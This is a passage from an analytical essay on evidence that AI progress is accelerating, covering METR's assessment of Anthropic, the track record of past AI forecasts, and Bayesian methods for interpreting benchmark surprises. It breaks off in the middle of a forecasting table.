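A combined trend can accelerate even when none of its parts do. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found this in AI companies' revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so their combined growth rate rose as Anthropic became a larger share of the total. A chart of the best available models can accelerate in the same way when a lab that has been improving faster all along takes the lead.

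### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic avoids two of these problems because it follows a single lab and includes unreleased models. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people examined data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

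The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The earlier period already includes the first reasoning models, so this would be a further acceleration after the one Epoch AI dated to 2024.

METR had scores for unreleased models but did not try the models itself. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR could date an unreleased model by the day most Anthropic employees got access to it. Dating models this way keeps changes in the delay between internal access and public release from distorting the trend.

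### One step at Mythos Preview, or a steeper slope?

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organizations, citing a leap in hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. Its gain in finding flaws was less clear.

On AECI, the public models alone can be read as showing a single jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise progress at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was skeptical of that reading but considered it valid for the public data. He argues that the unreleased models rule it out. Adding the newest ones also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

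A simplified example shows why a few later models matter so much. Suppose the old rate was 15 points a year, and Mythos Preview arrived six months after the pace might have changed, scoring 7 points above the old trend. That score could be explained by a single 7-point jump, by a rise in the rate to 29 points a year, or by dprkay's combination of a jump and a smaller rise in the rate, to 1.63 times the old one.

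| Explanation | Points above the old trend at Mythos Preview | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| One jump, then the old rate | 7 | 7 |
| One jump, then 1.63 times the old rate | 7 | 11.7 |
| No jump, but a rate of 29 points a year from the start | 7 | 14 |

The unreleased models kept rising further above the old trend. This is strong evidence against a single jump, after which later models would still be only 7 points above the trend. But the predictions of the other two explanations differ by only about 2 points after six months, which is less than the uncertainty of a typical score.

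dprkay redrew METR's graph several ways and found that the combination matched the data quite well. Starting the faster trend ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to make use of it, gave a slope 1.69 times the old one. dprkay's own guess is that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently. The data are too noisy to confirm that, and dprkay acknowledges that the whole pattern may be noise.

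According to Brinsa, METR's confidence interval allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models. Different assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but the team said that 1.3 or 3 times the old rate would not have been surprising.

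The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Low scores just before the turning point would make the old slope too flat and the new one too steep. Suppose the true rate was 15 points a year throughout, but Anthropic's model in October 2025 scored 4 points below its true ability. If we used only the scores at the start, middle and end, the old rate would appear to be 12.5 points a year and the new one 19, a 1.5-fold acceleration even though the true rate was constant. METR used more than three models, which reduces this effect, but a slow stretch lasting several releases could distort the slopes in a similar way.

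Progress at Anthropic has therefore probably accelerated, but how much is very uncertain. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized the finding as Anthropic developing AI about twice as quickly as a year ago. METR's estimate, however, is about benchmark scores on well-specified tasks, and METR says how these scores relate to wider abilities is uncertain.

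### What Anthropic removed from the assessment

METR's conclusion also rests on evidence that readers can't see. Anthropic removed key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. In the published quotation, one Anthropic researcher favors a "redacted non-AI factor" as the explanation.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. A plausible reason for them is to protect the details from competitors. The details that best explain the acceleration are also likely to be the ones competitors would most like to copy, so Anthropic has the strongest commercial reason to hide the most informative evidence.

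METR kept control of its conclusions and could say whether they depended on redacted material. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing everything would not have settled the matter. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities work. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

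The difference between public and private statements matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold based on the speed of AI progress. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic reaches the threshold when two conditions are both met: capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup.

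In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said it seemed plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but says they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. That conclusion depends on Anthropic's rate of progress in 2024 and 2025 being a fair baseline, because doubling an unusually slow rate would not be enough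 to cross the threshold.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace is 1.9 times the old rate, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the pace would be about 1.2 times the old rate. METR thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

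The public evidence for the 80% is thin. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Employees who voted with emoji in informal polls estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Brinsa reports that METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

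The 12 and the 1.9 could both be roughly right, because faster researchers don't speed up everything else. Cotra separates progress into better methods and more training computation. If each used to supply half of the growth and only the methods improve faster, they have to improve three times as fast to double the total:

½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2.

Better methods require both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays fixed, the rate of improvement grows with the square root of labor. Improving methods two to three times as fast would then take four to nine times as much labor. Cotra raises this to about ten, because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

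Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions the assumption that computing power for experiments stayed the same. If AI makes each researcher more productive, Anthropic has a strong reason to give researchers more chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45.

If AI multiplies labor by *K* and the company also multiplies research computing by *K*, progress speeds up by a factor of *K*. On a logarithmic scale, labor accounts for 55% of that speedup and computing for 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research computing. METR ruled out growth in training computation as the cause, but that does not rule out research computing.

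The result depends on how easily Anthropic could get more chips. If each additional chip costs more than the last, the company will buy fewer and AI will deserve a larger share of the credit. In this model, AI gets 80% of the credit it shares with computing only if the cost of an additional chip rises about 2.5-fold with each doubling. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a summary written by an AI model, reports that Tadepalli considers rising costs likely but doubts they are this steep.

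The two sides may partly be answering different questions. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, the chips are also an indirect effect of AI. METR could then be right that the acceleration would mostly disappear without AI, and Tadepalli could also be right that it would shrink a great deal if the company couldn't expand its research computing. The second point matters to forecasters because it means the faster pace depends on continued spending.

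More research computing would also reduce the labor speedup Cotra needs. If labor and computing grow by the same factor, doubling or tripling the pace of progress in methods takes two to three times as much labor, instead of four to nine. The employees' estimate of 12 would then be a poor guide to how much useful research AI adds. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted much of the bottleneck analysis.

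### Real work at OpenAI and Google

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He compared time horizons estimated from capability scores with data on how agents perform inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's for the same models.

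The gap is even larger for the best model available on September 1. Naam's reconstruction gives it a time horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

Progress can accelerate even if agents' time horizons are much shorter on real tasks than on benchmarks. If the real-task horizon were always one thirtieth of the benchmark horizon, both would still grow at the same rate. Naam's stronger evidence is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations predicted.

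However, the real tasks, like those behind OpenAI's success rates, were not a fixed test, and harder assignments would hide some of the progress. Some requests may also be impossible. If 15% are, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, so even a large improvement on feasible tasks may barely change the 80% time horizon. Naam responds in an addendum to this objection and to the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies in his data.

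His criticism does not contradict METR's estimate, which concerns a different lab and is limited to well-specified tasks. But it is a reason not to assume that a doubled pace on benchmarks means a doubled pace in everything else. METR shares some of this concern about its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update on public models, concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

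OpenAI's November figures include three research outputs, but only its internal version of the Epoch index measures the models rather than the researchers' activity. OpenAI had warned in September that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with its measures of activity, though it said many employees felt agents were meaningfully speeding up research.

Google DeepMind provided the clearest contrast with Anthropic, reporting in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI was writing most of its production code. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reported that the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment.

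In an interview a few weeks later, however, Google DeepMind chief Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). But AI can contribute to every model without speeding up progress, for example if it only makes up for ideas becoming harder to find. The lab had also released Gemini 4 Neon since the October report, so its pace may have changed. The internal index would be better evidence of a change than the interview, but only if Google DeepMind publishes scores for its newer models, including any unreleased ones.

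## How past forecasts of AI progress fared

Forecasters have to use capability measurements whose meaning is still disputed. We can learn which methods work by comparing recorded forecasts with what happened. Since 2021, most scored forecasts have underestimated AI's progress in mathematics and the revenue of AI companies. Overestimates have been less common and were mainly about a few benchmarks and how much the public would worry about AI.

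### The MATH benchmark, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley asked forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks as of June 30 in each of the next four years. The forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition problems for high-school students, on which the best model then scored 6.9%. Steinhardt published the first results in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022).

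| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2, recognizing actions in videos | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10, recognizing images that someone has altered to fool the model | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The forecasters expected AI to score more than 50% on the MATH benchmark by 2025. This seemed bold at the time and surprised Steinhardt, but AI reached that level three years early. When his group released the benchmark, at least one person called it pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

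Some of the error came from the contest itself. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter, and the 50.3% result appeared on the day the forecasts came due, so a one-day delay would have made the miss much smaller. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, which used software without that limit. Its forecast for 2026 still put a score of 50.3% at around the 75th percentile.

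MATH was new, so forecasters had hardly any trend to extrapolate. A reader of Steinhardt's post suggested looking instead at how quickly scores had risen on other benchmarks after their release. On LAMBADA, the best score had gone from 7.3% to 49% within a year, almost exactly what happened on MATH. The reader picked this example after the fact, but a collection of such cases could have justified a much wider forecast range.

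Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023 and did well, as he reported in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The MATH result of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters got MATH about right but again missed MMLU by a wide margin.

### The 2022 tournament

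The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test in 2022, with 169 participants. Some were experts in a relevant field and others were superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record of predicting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability each group assigned to what AI went on to achieve.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
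|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four misses are weaker evidence than four independent misses would be, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have missed all four. The participants were too optimistic about removing carbon dioxide from the air, though. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tons in 2024 and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions with known answers, on subjects from AI to nuclear weapons, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

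An earlier Metaculus contest had a similar split. According to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, an analysis published by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, the forecasts had no overall bias when all questions were pooled. But participants underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI publications. Forecasts can therefore look unbiased on average despite large errors in opposite directions.

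### Forecasts for 2025

Around the end of 2024, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest about the coming year. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The table uses results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The starting scores include those of o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024.

| Question | Start | Median forecast | Result |
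|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
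| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were much better than those of 2021. The largest error was on Cybench, where some respondents had adjusted their forecasts because they thought labs would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny, but the labs published them. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents overestimated progress, partly because labs were training their models to do well on it.

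The revenue forecasts were about half the true figure, partly because the survey's starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The three companies' combined revenue had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. Many respondents also underestimated growth. They expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting point, but it grew about 4.8-fold.

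Ajeya Cotra, who finished third in the survey, made the same mistake. Cotra reported on the blog Planned Obsolescence predicting revenue of about $17 billion, while being somewhat too optimistic about most benchmarks.

Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their beliefs about long-term risks. So if someone forecasts next year's benchmark scores well, that is little reason to trust their forecasts for the next decade.

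### Forecasts for 2026 and beyond

Mathematics produced the largest errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expected it sooner, with the median expert giving a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result.

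Todd, a member of the panel, had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas than there turned out to be.

Several other forecasts for the end of 2026 came true early:

| Question | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
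| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most of the panel) | reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Even optimistic forecasters seem to have been too cautious about LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030. According to Todd, AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

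AI may also have caught up with human forecasters sooner than they expected. The statistician Nate Silver gave AI 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen gave it one or two, on a podcast mentioned in Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* The median superforecaster on a panel expected AI to beat top human forecasters by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably matched superforecasters.

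Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the importance of that result. In *Not So Fast*, the company points out that some of the test's questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, are easy to settle from databases and unlike the unfamiliar political questions its clients ask.

Forecasts of AI's effects on the wider world have underestimated change less consistently. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large changes in economic output or employment by now. In January 2026, Cotra made ten predictions about particular tasks, and *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scored them in August. By then, AI had earned a perfect score at the Mathematical Olympiad and finished a Pokémon game, but it was still far from being able to organize a wedding for 100 guests. Cotra judged that such milestones were arriving 30% to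 50% faster than predicted. But Cotra had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which also tends to make them easier for AI.

### Extrapolation against judgment

The 2022 tournament compared human judgment with two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Individually, neither superforecasters nor experts beat either rule. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

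This result covers all 38 questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would have done very badly on MATH. The Institute's summary doesn't give separate scores for the AI questions, so the tournament is good evidence for extrapolation in general but weaker evidence about AI.

Forecasters who extrapolate also have to choose which trend to extend. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Progress stayed on the new trend, and these early forecasts turned out too slow. Extending the recent trend would have worked better here, but that approach fails whenever a fast period turns out to be temporary.

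Todd also made a mistake about scale. On a benchmark where models still score low, a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. If a score has gone from 5% to 10% in a year, a forecaster who adds 5 points a year expects 25% three years later, while one who doubles the score each year expects 80%. The score can't keep doubling as it nears 100%, so a forecaster needs an S-shaped curve for the later years.

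The 2025 survey includes evidence both for and against forecasting by extending past trends. Some people who guessed too low on Cybench had ignored the trend and reasoned that the tasks were hard. Some expected the SWE-bench Verified score to keep climbing steeply, but its growth slowed. Extending the growth rate of earlier years gave better revenue forecasts than expecting a slowdown, but those forecasts were still much too low.

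### Whether insiders forecast better

Someone inside a lab can know the answer to a forecasting question before it closes. In a comment on Steinhardt's second post, a participant in Hypermind's contest and the 2022 tournament said he had skipped the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Another reader replied that a prediction market should welcome such knowledge, and a third objected that employees and testers have a duty to keep secrets. If well-informed people usually skip such questions, tournament results will underestimate how well insiders can forecast.

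This kind of advantage lasts only as long as the release lag. An employee who has used the next model knows little about a model the lab will train in three years. Lab leaders also have a reason to predict rapid progress, since such predictions can attract investors and staff or support the regulation they want.

The best-known miss came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who predicted in March 2025: "In 3 to 6 months… AI is writing 90 percent of the code" (quoted in jessicata's *2025 in AI predictions*). He didn't specify whose code or how to count it. jessicata judged the prediction false "in the relevant sense" as of September 2025 and rejected a simple count of lines, because a short script can generate any number of them. One reader thought lines of code were the natural measure but agreed that Amodei was probably wrong. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against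 reality* (2026) also lists the prediction as a miss. A year later, AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code, so Amodei's main error was timing.

Todd thinks this is typical. Anyone who took lab leaders' "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done fairly well. But some of their predictions were further off. In 2024, Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, a prediction jessicata rated mostly false.

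In AI Forecast Ledger's September 2026 count, only one of five settled predictions had come true, that of an Olympiad gold medal. The site deliberately collects the "loudest" predictions, so this count isn't a fair estimate of insiders' accuracy. jessicata similarly warns that people who make notable short-term predictions tend to expect impressive AI.

Insiders have underestimated progress too. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. In May 2026, one of its models disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Erdős.

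Other predictions are hard to score. Julian Schrittwieser of Anthropic predicted that models would be able to work autonomously for eight hours by mid-2026. Todd noted in the spring that Claude Opus 4.6 could do 14-hour tasks half the time, but reached 80% reliability only on one-hour tasks. Schrittwieser was therefore right if a 50% success rate is enough, but probably wrong if the standard is 80%.

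Insiders seem to have been closer than academic researchers or superforecasters on the speed of recent progress, but the comparison is rough. The researchers and superforecasters gave probabilities on fixed questions, while lab leaders mostly made public remarks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on events six to 24 months away, with separate accuracy records for different types of forecasters. If lab staff took part under rules about confidential information, these records could settle whether insiders forecast better.

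### Why the AI Futures Project moved its forecast into 2027

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. At first, events moved more slowly than the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated in February that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%. For example, the scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, grew slightly faster than predicted.

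The group's main milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go without AI. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member, gave a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029. His version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 in November.

Then METR published its assessment of Anthropic. The group calculated from it that AI was already making progress there about 1.7 times as fast. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said they all now expected the milestone in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They called METR's report the largest single influence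 on the change.

One number could change their forecast this much because their model contains a feedback loop. Better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI, so a small change in the loop's strength can shift the result by years. Before the report, they had little direct evidence of that strength. In the spring, Todd had estimated that AI was speeding up overall progress by only about 1.2 times. This estimate was based on a view of researchers' productivity that the AI Futures team told Todd it shared.

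The group checked the new date with several methods:

| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's judgment about which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research work is automated | late 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them | mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's model that have a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

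The first three don't assume that automation will speed up progress further, so the new forecast doesn't depend entirely on the feedback loop. But they aren't independent checks, because they mostly rely on recent data from or about Anthropic.

The fourth method treats 1.7 as if it were known exactly, although METR would not have been surprised by a total pace of 1.3 or 3 times the old one. A forecaster could take that uncertainty into account with Bayes' rule. Suppose the prior chance of such a large speedup is 4%, and METR's findings are ten times as likely if the speedup is real as if it isn't. The updated chance is

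(0.04 × 10) ÷ (0.04 × 10 + 0.96) ≈ 29%.

If the findings are 100 times as likely, the updated chance is 81%. How far a forecaster should update therefore depends mainly on how often an assessment like METR's would report a large speedup that hadn't occurred. METR published quickly and warned that its modeling might contain errors, though it thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

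Skeptics dispute both the size of the speedup and what would follow from it. If Tadepalli is right that research computing caused much of the acceleration, AI's share of it falls to 44% and the factor falls from 1.7 to about 1.4. In September, before METR's report, Naam (2026) argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He added that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same.

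Mowshowitz made the opposite criticism, that anyone who changed their mind this much in November had been wrong before. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had already estimated the speedup at 1.5 or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, but the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Mowshowitz thought people at the labs had been saying for some time that their private information pointed to rapid progress. METR had no product to sell, so forecasters who had discounted those statements as self-interested had more reason to believe its report.

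## How to forecast from a record of selected results

The AI Futures Project had to decide how far one report should move its forecast, and anyone who follows AI releases faces a smaller version of that decision every few months. An invented example shows one way to make it. A capability index has been rising by 12 points a year, and a lab releases a model every four months, so each new model usually gains about 4 points. The gains have a standard deviation of 2 points, which is the size of a typical surprise. The next model gains 9 points.

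### From points to months

At one point a month, 9 points equal nine months of progress, but only four months have passed, so the new model is five months ahead of the trend. As with o1-mini, the rate should be calculated from results before the release, because including the new model would make the surprise look smaller.

"Five months ahead" is a safer description than "27 points a year, or 2.25 times the old rate," because it doesn't imply that the faster pace will last. The 27-point figure counts only the best four months, and the apparent acceleration depends on where the forecaster starts counting. If the two models before this one each gained 4 points, the lab has gained 13 points in the last eight months, which is 1.6 times the old rate, and 17 in the last twelve, which is 1.4 times.

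### Luck and selection

The extra 5 points are 2.5 times the typical surprise. If surprises follow a normal distribution, a gain at least this far above the trend has about a 0.6% chance of occurring in any one release. With three releases a year, that would happen roughly once in 54 years, so ordinary luck on a single measure is a poor explanation.

However, most forecasters follow more than one measure. Someone who watches 20 independent measures, each with three releases a year, has a 31% chance of seeing at least one surprise this large in a given year. Real benchmarks overlap, which lowers that figure. But anyone who hears about a result *because* it is surprising should allow for the unsurprising ones that nobody mentioned.

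The lab may also have selected its best result. If the typical surprise of 2 points comes entirely from measurement error, each score has a typical error of about 1.4 points, because the errors in two scores combine to 1.4 × √2 ≈ 2. The best of ten equally good variants would then score about 2.2 points too high on average, calculated as for Meta's 27 variants, which would account for almost half of the extra 5 points.

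The number of attempts at each problem can matter even more. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. If the old model had one attempt at each problem and the new one had ten, comparing their scores is nearly useless.

An outside index can include benchmarks that the lab left out of its announcement, but it has its own errors, which can be lopsided. Epoch AI gives the December 2024 version of Gemini 2.0 Flash a score of 135.2, with an interval from 124.3 to 136.9. The true score could easily be several points lower but hardly any higher. For a model like that, 2 points would understate the typical surprise.

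In the example, the lab doesn't disclose how many variants it tested, so the forecaster can't correct the score for selection or rule selection out as an explanation.

### What the next release can show

The explanations make different predictions about the next model:

- If the extra 5 points were a fluke, the next model will make 4 points of real progress but lose the 5 points of luck, so its score will fall by about 1.
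- After a level jump, the next model will gain about 4 points, as usual.
- If the slope has doubled, it will gain about 8.

Suppose the forecaster considers a fluke 30% likely, a level jump 50% and a doubled slope 20%. These are judgments, and the forecaster should write them down before the next release. Bayes' rule then gives the update:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result under one explanation ÷ chance under the other).

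If surprises are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, the likelihood ratio for a doubled slope against a level jump is *e*^(gain − 6). A gain of 6 points, halfway between the two predictions, leaves their relative odds unchanged. Each additional point multiplies the odds of a doubled slope over a level jump by about 2.7.

| Gain of the next model | Fluke | Level jump | Doubled slope |
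|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| −1 | 93% | 7% | under 1% |
| 2 | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| 4 | 2% | 93% | 5% |
| 6 | under 1% | 71% | 29% |
| 8 | under 1% | 25% | 75% |

One more release can therefore give strong evidence of whether the slope has doubled, but a smaller increase takes longer to detect. If the rate had risen by only half, each new model would gain 6 points instead of 4, and one 6-point gain would multiply the odds of a faster slope by just 1.65. It would take four such releases, or 16 months, to shift the odds as far as a single 8-point gain does when the question is whether the slope has doubled.

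The truth may also be a mixture, such as 2 points of luck and a 3-point jump. The calculation treats each surprise as independent, but if the next model benefits from the same leaked test questions as this one, its high score adds little evidence.

### When the release lag changes

A model can also look early because the lab released it sooner after finishing it. In months,

visible progress = time passed + lag at the start − lag at the end.

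If the lag shrinks from six months to three over a year, outsiders see 15 months of progress in 12 (12 + 6 − 3). On the example index, that is 15 points instead of 12, so progress looks 25% faster even though the lab's pace hasn't changed.

The same change between two releases would explain most of the surprise in the example. Outsiders should then have expected a gain of 4 + 3 = 7 points, and the actual gain of 9 is only one typical surprise above that. If the lag stays at three months, the next model will gain 4 points, just as it would after a level jump. A shrinking lag can't keep producing extra progress, because a lab can't release a model before building it.

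*How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, an essay by Buck on the blog of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, gives examples of the lag between progress inside a lab and its public disclosure. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before its release and kept o1 secret for about ten months. Anthropic published test results for Mythos Preview one month after it began using the model internally. These lags are measured between different points, so the comparison is rough, but competition seems to have shortened them. Buck's median guess is that working at a frontier lab provides about as much useful information as seeing 2.5 months into the future.

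Lags of this size can't explain the main acceleration in the public data. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two years before, with the rate increasing by 90% in April 2024. A shrinking lag could produce that by itself only if it fell by about 0.9 × 24 ≈ 22 months, more than twice the longest lag Buck mentions.

### A trend with occasional jumps

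Extending the old line from the new model's score gives a gain of 12 points over the next year. Each of the three releases has a typical surprise of 2 points, so the standard deviation of their total is 2 × √3 ≈ 3.5 points. The 90% range is therefore about 6 to 18 points.

That range leaves no room for another jump. A simple alternative is

gain per release = 4 + ordinary surprise + possible jump,

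where the jump is 5 points with a probability of 10% and otherwise zero. Over three releases, there is a 73% chance of no jump, a 24% chance of one and a 3% chance of more. The range becomes 7 to 21 points, so it widens mostly at the top.

The forecaster must also allow for doubt about the newest model. Excluding any new jumps, the expected gain over the next year is 7 points if that model's score was a fluke, 12 if it was a level jump and 24 if the slope has doubled. The last row of the table combines these cases, weighted by their earlier probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%.

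| Forecast for the next year | Median gain | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 12 | 6 to 18 |
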